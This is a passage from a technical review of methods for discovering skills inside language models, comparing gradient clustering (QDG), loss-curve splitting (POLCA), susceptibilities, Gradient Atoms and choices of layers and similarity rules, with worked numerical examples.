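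Miller and Alexander also compared each clustering with the next finer one. Adjusted mutual information between the two was around 0.7 to 0.8. For most settings, the finer clusters drew on average more than 80 percent of their members from a single coarser cluster. Only 8 of the roughly 200 clusters drew less than half of their members from any single coarser cluster. Miller and Alexander conclude that new clusters form mainly when old ones split.

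The scores of 0.7 to 0.8 support this less strongly than they seem to. Splitting one of two equal clusters in half, with nothing else changed, gives an adjusted mutual information of about 0.8, while splitting one of 19 equal clusters gives about 0.99. Miller and Alexander themselves note that each additional cluster is a smaller relative change when there are already many. A score of 0.7 to 0.8 between 19 and 20 clusters therefore implies that many biographies changed clusters for reasons other than the split.

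Both results can hold because the studies cover different ranges, which meet only at 20 clusters. Dividing 30,000 biographies into 20 clusters puts an average of 1,500 in each, while dividing GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters puts an average of 50 in each. If the data have a few broad divisions, most runs will find them, and agreement between runs stays level as long as the requested number of clusters is low enough. With more clusters, the algorithm has to split regions that have no natural boundaries, and small differences between runs change where the splits fall. Smaller clusters also have a larger share of their members near a border, so the same amount of noise reassigns more of them.

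The random starts of k-means could produce the same decline even in data with clear groups. If there are three equal groups and the starting centers are three randomly chosen samples, each group gets exactly one center 22 percent of the time. With ten groups and ten centers, this happens less than 0.05 percent of the time, and k-means often can't recover from a bad start if the groups are far apart. Falling agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that the finer groups are absent, though better starting rules and repeated runs reduce the problem. The studies also use different data, algorithms and scores, so their results can't be combined into one curve.

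QDG's 400 clusters of 25 samples are closer in size to the finest clusters in the GPT-2 study than to any in the Twitter study, which is a reason to expect imperfect agreement. Michaud and colleagues ran their clustering with many numbers of clusters, but they compared the runs only by cluster size. Computing the ARI and the containment score between runs with, say, 200, 400 and 800 clusters would need no new gradients. On the parity problem, comparing each run with the 500 true subtasks in the same way could show whether agreement peaks near 500 clusters.

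## Which signal is compared and how similarity is measured

The number of clusters affects how the algorithm uses the table of similarities, but not the table itself. To build the table, the researcher chooses what to record for each sample, such as a gradient, a loss curve or a set of activations, and how to turn two records into a single number for how alike they are. Most methods bundle these choices, but they can be made separately. QDG records gradients and compares them by angle, though a researcher could compare the same gradients by another rule or compare activations by angle.

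### From cosines to links

QDG converts each cosine $C$ into an angular similarity, $1-\arccos(C)/\pi$. This preserves the order of the pairs by similarity but changes the relative strengths of their links, which spectral clustering uses. The table compares this conversion with two alternatives. One is the rule from Michaud and colleagues' toy model, $1+C$, halved here so that it also runs from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect the clusters. The other keeps positive cosines and sets negative ones to zero.

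| Cosine | Angular similarity | One plus cosine, halved | Negative cosines set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under QDG's rule, the link between two samples with nothing in common is more than half as strong as the link between two with a cosine of 0.9. Every sample has thousands of these unrelated links, and together they can outweigh the links within its group. In the earlier example, with 400 equal groups of 25 and a cosine of 0.31 inside each group, less than 0.3 percent of a sample's total link strength comes from links to its own group.

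If unrelated samples had cosines of exactly zero, clipping the negative values would raise the share of link strength inside a sample's own group to 100 percent. But real cosines scatter around zero, and about half are positive. With a typical scatter of 0.03, as in the 1,000-dimensional toy model, the positive cosines with unrelated samples would add up to about 125 per sample, compared with 7 from the sample's own group. Between 5 and 6 percent of the link strength would then stay inside the group, still about twenty times the share under QDG's rule.

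A larger share doesn't guarantee different clusters. When all samples have the same total link strength, adding a constant to every link brings the eigenvalues closer together but doesn't change the eigenvectors, so the samples' new coordinates stay the same. The choice matters more when groups differ in size. In QDG's table, a group's eigenvalue drops below the rest roughly in proportion to the group's size, so large groups stand out first. With clipping and no noise, every group would be cut off from the rest, so a group of 5 would stand out as clearly as a group of 500. Clipping should therefore make rare skills easier to find, but it would also make accidental clumps and stray samples stand out more.

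The rules also treat opposed gradients differently. If the gradients of two samples have a negative cosine, a small parameter change that lowers the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. This can happen when the model uses the same parameters for both samples but the samples require different answers. Such a pair arguably shares a mechanism, but QDG gives it a weaker link than an unrelated pair, and clipping treats it as unrelated. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would join the two samples. Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as a search for samples whose gradients have a *nonzero* cosine similarity. Read strictly, that includes opposed gradients, but their formula gives these the lowest similarity.

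They don't report language-model clusters for any other rule. Testing others would take little work, because all of these rules start from the same table of cosines.

### What rescaling removes

QDG also divides each gradient by its own length before comparing it with others. The length mostly reflects how far the model's probability for the correct token is from 1. In the gradient with respect to the model's final scores, which it converts into probabilities, the entry for the correct token is its probability minus one, and the entry for every other token is that token's probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.91, the entry is −0.09. At 0.999, it is −0.001, so the whole gradient is likely to be on the order of ninety times shorter. Samples at either probability pass the loss filter of 0.1 nats.

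Normalization makes the two samples count equally. The drawback is that the direction of the near-certain sample's gradient depends partly on how the last 0.1 percent of probability is distributed among wrong tokens. That distribution may have little to do with the skill used to predict the right token.

Normalizing the whole gradient leaves the relative sizes of its components unchanged. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, argues that a few directions of high curvature, in which small parameter changes have large effects on the loss, dominate any decomposition of gradients unless they are scaled down. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so QDG would treat them as nearly identical. Scaling the first component to a tenth of its size gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Rosser makes this kind of correction by dividing the component in each direction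 by the square root of that direction's estimated curvature before normalizing. QDG has no such step, so the two procedures could produce quite different clusters from the same gradients.

Gordon and colleagues first scale each column of their susceptibility table to a variance of one, so that the components with the largest responses don't dominate the distances. They then center each row, which removes a sample's general tendency to produce high or low responses and leaves only the differences between components.

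An example with three components shows how much this second step can matter. Let samples A, B and C have the responses (5, 6, 7), (1, 2, 3) and (7, 6, 5). Before centering, A is closer to C (distance 2.8) than to B (distance 6.9). After centering, A and B both become (−1, 0, 1) and C becomes (1, 0, −1), so the nearest neighbor of A changes from C to B.

In Pythia-14M, 71 percent of the variance lies along the first principal component, the pattern across the columns that accounts for the most variation. Gordon and colleagues treat centering the rows as equivalent to removing this component. That is exactly true only if the component weights all columns equally, but if it comes close, the 510 clusters rest on roughly the remaining 29 percent of the variance. Centering is sensible because the shared variation would otherwise swamp the distinctions between samples, but the researchers don't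 show which clusters would appear without it.

Gordon and colleagues' centering and QDG's normalization also discard different information. Dividing by length makes (−1, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 3) identical, while subtracting the mean leaves them unchanged and 2.8 apart. If the model relies on a skill heavily for some samples and lightly for others, QDG's normalization would put all of those samples close together, while centering could stretch them out or split them.

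### Activations, gradients and effects

Whatever the rule, its result depends on the signal. Activations describe what the network computed from the context, whereas a gradient also depends on which token came next. For a single weight matrix and a single position in the text, the gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and an error signal $\delta$ that training sends back from the output. The dot product of two such gradients separates into two factors:

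$$\langle \delta a^{\top}, \delta' a'^{\top}\rangle = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a').$$

The cosine of the gradients is therefore the cosine of the activations times the cosine of the error signals. If two samples' activations have a cosine of 0.9 and their error signals have a cosine of 0.1, their gradients have a cosine of 0.09. Clustering by activations would probably group these samples together, but clustering by gradients probably would not.

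The error signal starts from the correct token, so samples with the same correct token tend to have similar signals. This helps explain why most QDG clusters contain a single correct token, and why QDG had trouble grouping induction samples, where the copied tokens differ. The explanation is only partial because a full gradient sums contributions from many positions and matrices.

The widest range of signals for skill clustering comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They wanted to find behaviors of Pythia-70M automatically and then trace the circuit behind each. They tried five signals:

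- activations of the model's layers
- activations of features from sparse autoencoders
- estimated effects of the model's own components on the prediction
- estimated effects of the sparse autoencoder features
- gradients with respect to the parameters, as in QDG

A component's estimated effect is roughly how much the loss would change if its activation were zero. The researchers calculate it by multiplying the activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and raising it would lower the loss by 0.3 per unit, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature that is highly active but has no effect on the next token influences the activation clusters but not the effect clusters.

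Contexts differ in length, so the researchers either kept the values at the last few positions or summed them over the whole context. This choice, too, can change the clusters. Summing discards word order, while keeping only the last positions may discard a distant word that determines the answer.

Marks and colleagues clustered gradients differently from the other four signals. For those four, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 samples, converting cosines to angular similarities as in QDG. For gradients, they increased the number of samples to 100,000, which was too many for spectral clustering, so they used k-means instead. They also compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which should matter least because it typically changes a cosine by less than 0.01. Any difference between gradient clusters and activation clusters could therefore come from the algorithm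 or the samples as easily as from the signal.

Marks and colleagues give no score for how well the signals agree, and they call the evaluation of their clusters an important open problem. But their circuits show that a cluster with an obvious theme can combine several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb, using one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to", where an object comes before "to". The two mechanisms run largely separately until the last layer.

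In another cluster, the model continues sequences such as a 3 followed later by a 4. Part of the circuit handles succession in general, and part recognizes the repetition of one specific token. A person reading these samples would see one skill, but the model combines at least two. Similar records are therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than QDG's rationale suggests.

### Loss curves, whole and split

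Loss curves show when the model learned to predict a sample, whereas gradients from a finished model show which parameters matter for predicting it. Clustering loss curves can merge two unrelated skills if the model learns both at the same time.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, compared loss curves with embeddings on LEGO, a synthetic task with known skills, where the model reasons through chains of variable assignments. Embeddings are vectors that represent the content of a text. The researchers tried several kinds, both from models trained for the task and from existing models, and clustering them recovered the skills with at most 39 percent accuracy. Clustering each example's losses over the course of ten training runs reached 61 percent.

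Losses did better in this comparison, but they had the advantage of coming from ten runs with different random starts, and coincidences in the timing of one run are unlikely to recur in all ten. Even with this advantage, clustering by loss misassigned about four examples in ten. Gradients can do much better on some problems. Rosser cites the 2025 work on mode-conditioning, where gradient clustering recovered known groups with an F1 score of 98.7 percent. That figure comes from different data, and groups that differ more are presumably easier to recover, so it doesn't show which signal is better.

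In an addition task from Chen and colleagues, the skills are the digit positions. Kangaslahti and colleagues added another skill to this answer key, carrying a one from the previous position. They trained a three-layer model with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on 5,000 output digits during training. The digit positions have clearly different loss curves, so clustering the curves recovers the positions fairly well, but it doesn't recover carrying. If the answer key had contained only digit positions, ordinary loss curves would have looked like a good signal.

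To find carrying, the researchers split each sample's loss with a method they call POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. Between two checkpoints, the parameters move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. Along one direction $b$ (a vector of length 1), they move a distance $m_t = b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$. POLCA estimates how much of the change in a sample's loss comes from this movement:

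$$\text{POLCA}_t(x,b) \approx m_t\,\big(b\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\,m_t^2 .$$

The first term multiplies the distance by the slope of the sample's loss along $b$. The second term corrects for curvature. It estimates $\lambda_t(x,b)$ from the curvature over the whole dataset because computing it for every sample would take too long. Adding up these contributions over training gives the sample one curve per direction.

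Suppose that over some interval, movement along one direction lowers a sample's loss by 0.20 and movement along another raises it by 0.15. The split curves show these changes separately, while the ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.05.

Kangaslahti and colleagues used 50 directions, one for every 200 training steps, chosen for high curvature. For each direction, they dropped the digits whose loss rose along it, on average 2,361 out of 5,000, and clustered the curves of the rest. They looked for the cluster with the highest share of digits that receive a carry. They compared POLCA with clustering curves of the ordinary loss, its change from step to step, the squared slope along each direction (an estimate of Fisher information), and loss changes due to individual parameters instead of directions. They also tried POLCA with other sets of directions.

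| Signal | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Recall of carries | Share of clusters with late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Squared slope | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| Individual parameters | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, directions from shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
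| POLCA, standard directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

Recall is the share of all carries that the cluster contains. A late breakthrough is a sharp change after step 1,000, by which time the average loss has leveled off.

The scores for ordinary losses are close to chance. With random digits, 45 percent of tens digits and just under 50 percent of hundreds digits receive a carry, so nearly half the digits in a cluster that ignored carrying would have received one. The score of 0.973 is far higher, but it is the best result from a large number of clusters, since each direction has its own clustering. Picking the best result can't alone explain the gap, because squared slopes and individual parameters had similar numbers of chances to produce a high score and did worse. The recall figures are somewhat inflated because they leave out digits that the clustering algorithm marked as outliers. The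 researchers also chose the clustering settings that performed best on this task, where they knew the answer.

The result for random directions supports stability, since directions chosen without regard to the model still produce a cluster in which 90 percent of the digits receive a carry. Splitting the loss evidently matters more than the choice of directions, at least for finding this skill. Random directions are much worse at showing late breakthroughs, though. The clusters found with different sets of directions may also contain different digits, even if each has a high share of carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues measure each set against the answer key but don't compare the clusterings with one another.

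They repeated the experiment with a model of about 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Ordinary text has no answer key, so they labeled clusters by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if at most two parts of speech accounted for 70 percent of a cluster at one of these positions. They excluded 4 of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

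One of these clusters contains predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering the ordinary losses revealed only a fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. Along another direction, the algorithm found one cluster of noun phrases that rename the noun before them and another of similar phrases, such as list items, that don't. When the loss on one cluster falls, the loss on the other rises. Comparing by cosine separates such opposed samples, although the model seems to handle both by movement along the same direction.

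The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker than the evidence from arithmetic. Parts of speech are broad categories, and the researchers don't report how often a random group of tokens would qualify for a simple label. Each cluster had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, so a skill that applies to less than 2.4 percent of tokens couldn't form its own cluster.

### Susceptibilities under two kinds of noise

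The most controlled comparison of signals on a language model comes from Gordon and colleagues, who changed one part of the definition of susceptibility and kept the samples and the clustering algorithm. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to a sample with context $x$ and next token $y$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ is a setting of the parameters near the trained one, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on the sample, $L(w)$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C(w)$ is the change in average loss when only component $C$ differs from its trained values. The covariance is computed over many such settings. The susceptibility is negative if changes to $C$ that raise the average loss tend to raise this sample's loss even more. In Pythia-14M, each sample has 32 susceptibilities, one per component.

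This covariance also gives how component $C$ responds when one sample gets extra weight. If the sample makes up an extra share $\epsilon$ of the data, the response is $\epsilon\,\chi^C_{xy}$ to first order, because susceptibilities average to zero over the original data.

The nearby settings follow a probability distribution, the localized posterior, whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big),$$

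where $L_n$ is the average loss on a sample of the data and $w^*$ is the trained setting. The first term favors settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to the trained model. The constants $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the two. For Pythia-14M, the researchers set them to 3 and 300 and drew 400 settings.

In theory, each sample's susceptibilities are a weighted sum over patterns in the text:

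$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi .$$

The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measure how much each pair of patterns (one in contexts, one in continuations) accounts for $y$ following $x$, and they depend only on the text. The responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depend on the model, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Two samples can therefore have similar susceptibilities because their tokens follow for similar reasons, or because the model doesn't respond to the pattern that distinguishes them. The formula treats every sample as a mixture of patterns, so a tight cluster should form only where one pattern dominates, much as QDG works best on monogenic samples.

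Susceptibilities are related to gradients but are not a reformulation of them. Gordon and colleagues say that a formal relationship with QDG's gradient clusters would hold if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, which roughly means that no direction of parameter change leaves the loss flat, but neural networks usually have many such directions.

To test whether the shape of the loss matters, the researchers set $n\beta$ to zero, which removes the term that favors low loss and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained parameters. They then recomputed the susceptibilities for the same 780,000 samples and clustered them with the same algorithm.

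| | Posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Mean token entropy within clusters | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Token entropy is higher when a cluster contains a more even mix of different tokens. The clusters also differ in coverage. Multiplying their number by their mean size shows that those from the posterior cover at most about 498,000 samples (64 percent), while those from Gaussian noise cover at most 163,000 (21 percent). Switching between the two therefore changes whether many samples belong to any cluster.

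The algorithm puts opening and closing quotation marks into separate clusters when it uses the posterior, but not when it uses Gaussian noise. In HTML, the posterior gives several clusters for the bracket that starts an opening tag and others for the one that starts a closing tag, whereas Gaussian noise gives a single cluster for closing tags and none for opening ones.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities from the posterior are in many ways better, and that the shape of the loss matters. The examples support this more strongly than the averages do. The researchers concede that there is no clear measure of cluster quality, and a clustering that lumped several skills together would also have larger clusters with more varied tokens. The quotation mark example is harder to dismiss because the two uses often involve the same token but differ in function, so sorting samples by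 their correct token couldn't separate them.

Part of the loss of detail may come from the rescaling. Under Gaussian noise, the components respond much more alike, and the first principal component carries 87 percent of the variance. If centering the rows removes most of that component, only around 13 percent of the variance is left for the clustering, less than half as much as with the posterior. The comparison shows that the signal has a large effect on the list of skills, but it doesn't show how many of the 288 clusters match any of the 510.

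### Several directions per document

Splitting losses by direction allows a sample to belong to several clusters. Rosser applies a similar idea to gradients and gives up clusters altogether. His method, Gradient Atoms, rebuilds each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_{ij}\,d_j .$$

Each $d_j$ is an *atom*, a direction in parameter space, and most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. A training document that teaches both arithmetic and list formatting can then be represented by one atom for each skill. Sample D from the three-parameter network, whose gradient was halfway between two modules, would no longer have to be assigned to only one of them.

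Rosser tested this on Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. He took one gradient per pair rather than per token, using only the 2.2 million parameters that fine-tuning changed. He then corrected the gradients for curvature, reduced each to 6,800 numbers, and learned a dictionary of 500 atoms from them.

He measured what he calls an atom's coherence by averaging the cosines between the original gradients of the 20 documents that draw on it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5: short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic, and sorting into several categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 457 scored below 0.1.

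The researcher still has to choose a granularity when using the dictionary. Grammar correction appears in three of the top 50 atoms and code generation in five, and the researcher has to decide whether these are separate skills. A sparsity penalty controls how many atoms are used to represent each document. At a penalty of 0.1, a typical atom is used for about 100 documents, which works out to roughly ten atoms per document. At 0.01, it is used for about 2,500, half of the dataset, and unrelated patterns blend together. At 1.0, all coefficients are zero. Rosser doesn't report whether the same atoms appear at penalties between these values.

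Because an atom is a direction in parameter space, one can add it to the model's parameters and see whether the behavior changes, a test that groups of samples don't allow. Rosser tried this with five atoms, using 100 questions for each and simple text patterns to detect the behavior. Moving the parameters along the atom for bulleted lists raised the frequency of such lists from 33 to 94 percent, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. The atom for yes-or-no answers could raise their frequency only from 39 to 51 percent but could also eliminate them.

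The suppression results are less convincing than the increase in bulleted lists. Large enough parameter changes make the model incoherent, as Rosser observed for the yes-or-no atom, and an incoherent model also stops giving yes-or-no answers. He reports no comparison with changes of the same size in random directions. But damage alone probably wouldn't produce bulleted lists in 94 percent of answers, so at least the bulleted-list atom seems to correspond to something the model uses.

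The bulleted-list atom had a coherence of only 0.103, while the yes-or-no atom had 0.647. With only five atoms, this is weak evidence that the similarity of gradients within a group is a poor guide to whether the group corresponds to a behavior one can control. A researcher who discarded loosely similar groups, as clustering algorithms tend to do, might have lost the bulleted-list atom, which had the largest effect.

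### Agreement between signals

None of these studies reports an ARI between clusterings of the same samples based on two different signals, and no such figure appears to have been published. Gordon and colleagues could compute one without rerunning a model, because they have susceptibilities from the posterior and from Gaussian noise for the same samples. Marks and colleagues clustered activations and estimated effects with the same algorithm, so they could also compute one if they used the same 8,192 samples for both.

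A low score would not prove that one of the signals is wrong. In the addition task, for example, one signal might group the tens and hundreds digits by position, and the other by whether they receive a carry. If half of the digits in each position receive a carry, then half of all pairs share a position, half share a carry status and a quarter share both, as expected by chance. The ARI is then zero, even though both clusterings correspond to real skills.

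A high score can also be misleading, because two signals may agree mainly by grouping samples by their correct token. Computing the ARI separately for each correct token, for example only among samples where it is a plain quotation mark, would remove that source of agreement.

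## Which layers and parameters are included

A researcher who compares gradients by angle has to decide which parameters to include. Leaving out a layer can rearrange the clusters or hardly change them, depending on how large the gradients are in that layer. Researchers who cluster activations also have to choose which layers to use, because each layer produces its own set.

### How blocks of parameters add up

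Divide the parameters into blocks, for example one per layer, and write $g_b$ for the part of a sample's gradient that belongs to block $b$. The dot product of two whole gradients is the sum of the dot products within the blocks, so their cosine is

$$\cos(g,g') = \sum_b \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g'_b\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}\,\cos(g_b,g'_b).$$

The cosine between two samples' gradients is a weighted sum of their cosines in each block, and the weights depend only on the gradients' lengths. For example, if two samples have a cosine of 0.9 in the first of two blocks and 0.1 in the second, their overall cosine will be close to 0.9 when both gradients are much longer in the first block.

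| Lengths in the first sample | Lengths in the second sample | Weights of the blocks | Cosine of the whole gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |

The samples are nearly identical in the first row and nearly unrelated in the second, although the cosines within the blocks are the same. In the third row, the two samples have most of their gradient in different blocks, so the weights add up to only 0.6. The overall cosine therefore couldn't exceed 0.6 even if the gradients pointed the same way in both blocks.

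Each block's weight is the product of two gradient lengths, which exaggerates differences between blocks. If one of twelve blocks has gradients five times as long as those in the other blocks, it gets 25/36 of the total weight, or 69 percent. The clusters then mostly reflect that one block, even though the researcher included all twelve.

A small block of parameters can dominate the cosine similarity between two samples' gradients. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles into categories. Apart from its token embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters. Of these, 102 were biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input. Summed over training, the gradients for the biases were slightly longer than those for all the other parameters together. If two samples both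 had gradients in that proportion, the biases would get about 56 percent of the weight in their cosine similarity.

Scaling each block's gradient to length 1 before comparing, as in the last row of the table, would prevent this. But if a sample barely uses a block, its gradient there is short and may point in a nearly arbitrary direction, and rescaling makes that gradient count as much as any other. Rescaling also hides which blocks a sample relies on, which is what QDG was supposed to detect.

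Susceptibilities avoid part of the problem, because Gordon and colleagues keep only one number per component and scale all components to the same variance. A component with a million parameters therefore counts no more than one with a thousand, and the numbers still show which samples a component responds to strongly. But when two components always respond alike, the same response counts twice, so the result still depends on how the researcher divides the model into components.

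### The output matrix

For one block, the output matrix, the effect on the clusters can be worked out exactly. This matrix, also called the unembedding, converts the final hidden state $h$ (the last set of activations) into a score for every token. Because the matrix affects a sample's loss only at the position where the model makes the prediction, the split of the dot product into error signals and activations holds for the whole block:

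$$\langle G, G'\rangle = \big[(p-e_y)\cdot(p'-e_{y'})\big]\,(h\cdot h'),$$

where $p$ lists the model's probabilities for all tokens and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The first factor compares the prediction errors and the second compares the final hidden states. Yeh and colleagues use a similar factorization to separate how alike two examples are to the model from how strongly the loss on each depends on its outputs.

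The errors depend heavily on the correct token. In $p-e_y$, the entry for the correct token is negative, and the other entries are positive and sum to its absolute value. The cosine between two samples' errors is therefore at least 0.5 if they have the same correct token and at most 0.5 if they don't.

Suppose "time" is the correct token in two samples whose contexts have little in common, so their hidden states have a cosine of only 0.4. Their gradients in the output matrix then have a cosine of at least 0.2. Two number sequences that continue with "12" and "35" might have hidden states with a cosine of 0.8, but if the model spreads the remaining probability thinly over different wrong tokens, their errors have a cosine near 0, and so do their gradients. Clustering by these gradients would tend to join the first pair and separate the second, even if only the second pair shares a skill.

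### What QDG leaves out

QDG takes its gradients from the attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Michaud and colleagues left out the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, the unembedding matrix, and the layer-norm parameters, which rescale activations between layers. In the model they used, the embedding and unembedding matrices contain about 51 million parameters, compared with 19 million in the rest of the model. If included, these two matrices would get nearly three quarters of the weight, assuming gradients were equally strong in every parameter.

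Michaud and colleagues give two reasons for leaving them out, which are their size and the possibility that their gradients reflect a sample's input and output more than the computation in between. For the unembedding, the factorization above supports the second reason. But leaving out the unembedding doesn't remove the influence of the correct token, because the error signal passes back through the unembedding into every earlier layer. Grouping samples by the correct token alone therefore remains an obvious baseline.

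The argument is weaker for the embedding matrix. Yeh and colleagues compared embedding gradients for the word "not" in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The dot product was 0.34 for two examples containing "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 when the second example used "not" in "not only". The gradient evidently depends on what the word does in its sentence, since it passes back through all the higher layers. But only tokens that occur in both samples contribute to the embedding similarity, so including the matrix would still favor samples with shared words.

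Michaud and colleagues excluded layer-norm gradients because, in toy experiments, these seemed to carry less information about clusters. This may not hold for a language model. Their results on the parity problem don't show whether it does, because they ran QDG there without the exclusions they made for the language model. They also don't mention excluding the biases inside the attention layers and MLPs. If these behave like the 102 biases in the news classifier, they could influence the clusters far more than we would expect from their number.

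Michaud and colleagues' language-model clusters all come from this one selection of parameters. Testing other selections would take less work than one might expect from the paper's computing times. The model has six layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, so the gradients divide into twelve blocks. The dot products of the blocks add up to the dot product of the whole, so computing a table of dot products for each block takes about as many multiplications as computing a single table for the whole. For 10,000 samples, the twelve tables would fit into 5 gigabytes. A researcher could then drop or reweight any block, recluster the samples, and calculate the ARI with the original clusters without computing another gradient.

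### Activation clusters from different layers

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) checked how much the choice of layer matters when clustering activations. To find the basic operations that language models use in multi-step reasoning, they applied k-means to the activations at each token while a model worked through a problem. Most of their results use 50 clusters and come from layer 17 of the 40 layers in Microsoft's Phi-4. One cluster appears when the model picks the nearest city in a route-planning problem, and another when it adds up distances.

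To test this choice, they repeated the clustering at every fifth layer, using route-planning answers from Phi-4 and from Phi-4-Reasoning, a version fine-tuned for reasoning. For each answer, they recorded what share of its tokens fell into each cluster. They then measured the distance between the shares $f$ and $g$ of two answers as

$$\chi(f,g)=\sum_i \frac{(f_i-g_i)^2}{f_i+g_i}.$$

Lippl and colleagues made a table of distances between answers for each layer, then correlated the tables. Layers 10 to 25 formed one highly correlated group and layers 30 to 40 a smaller one. The middle layers better reflected whether Phi-4 had tried every route or guessed, while the later layers mostly reflected which of the two models had written the answer. The paper describes its findings as robust to the choice of layer. That seems fair within the middle group, but starting from layer 35 would have given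 a different picture of what distinguishes the answers.

They tested the number of clusters in the same way, with 5, 30, 50 and 100 clusters at layer 17. The tables for 30, 50 and 100 clusters were highly correlated, and the correlation between 50 and 100 was above 0.98.

Like the rank-frequency curves, these correlations provide little evidence about whether the same tokens stay together, because shuffling the cluster labels among the tokens of each answer would leave the shares unchanged. Lippl and colleagues computed the ARI when they varied the number of answers used to fit the clusters, and found high consistency with five or more answers. They could also have computed it between layers, because every layer has activations for the same tokens.

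A second experiment suggests that no single layer suits every operation. Lippl and colleagues computed a vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on a cluster's tokens, then added it to Phi-4's activations while the model solved problems. With the best layer and strength, the vector for the nearest-city rule raised the share of routes following that rule by 56 percent over the baseline. At layer 17 with a fixed strength, it raised the share by only 0.7 percent.

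Lippl and colleagues call this rule the only exception at the fixed setting. But by their figures, the two vectors for comparing and checking also failed to increase the model's use of verification-related words there, although both had increased it more than sixfold at their best settings. This is only indirect evidence about clustering, because the layer where a vector changes behavior may differ from the layer where the operation forms a clear cluster.

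### The dispute over first and last layers

The best measurements of how gradients differ between layers come from influence estimation, which estimates which training examples helped or harmed a model's prediction on another example. A common method, TracIn, takes the dot product of the two examples' gradients. QDG calculates its cosines from the same quantity. To save computation, researchers usually restrict TracIn to a few layers, and for a long time they tended to choose the last.

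Yeh and colleagues argue for the first layer instead, because later layers contain logic that many examples share. Most examples therefore have sizable gradients there, but these largely cancel out over training. In their news classifier, they measured the average cosine between the gradients of two examples at each layer. They also used each layer to estimate which training examples most supported a prediction, deleted those examples, retrained the model, and recorded how the probability of the correct category changed. The probability should fall if the estimates are good.

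| Layer | Average cosine | Change in probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 |

The first layer also did much better in larger models. For a BERT model that recognizes toxic comments, deletion changed the probability by −0.100 when the researchers used the embedding layer and by −0.013 when they used the last layer. They add that their findings about the last layer may not hold for tasks with generated output, which include next-token prediction.

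In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the conclusion. They fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on classification tasks with some examples deliberately mislabeled. They then removed the 30 percent of examples with the lowest influence scores, retrained, and compared accuracy. The degree of cancellation in a layer predicted the resulting accuracy weakly or not at all. Early and middle attention layers generally worked best in the larger models, and later ones in the smallest. For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

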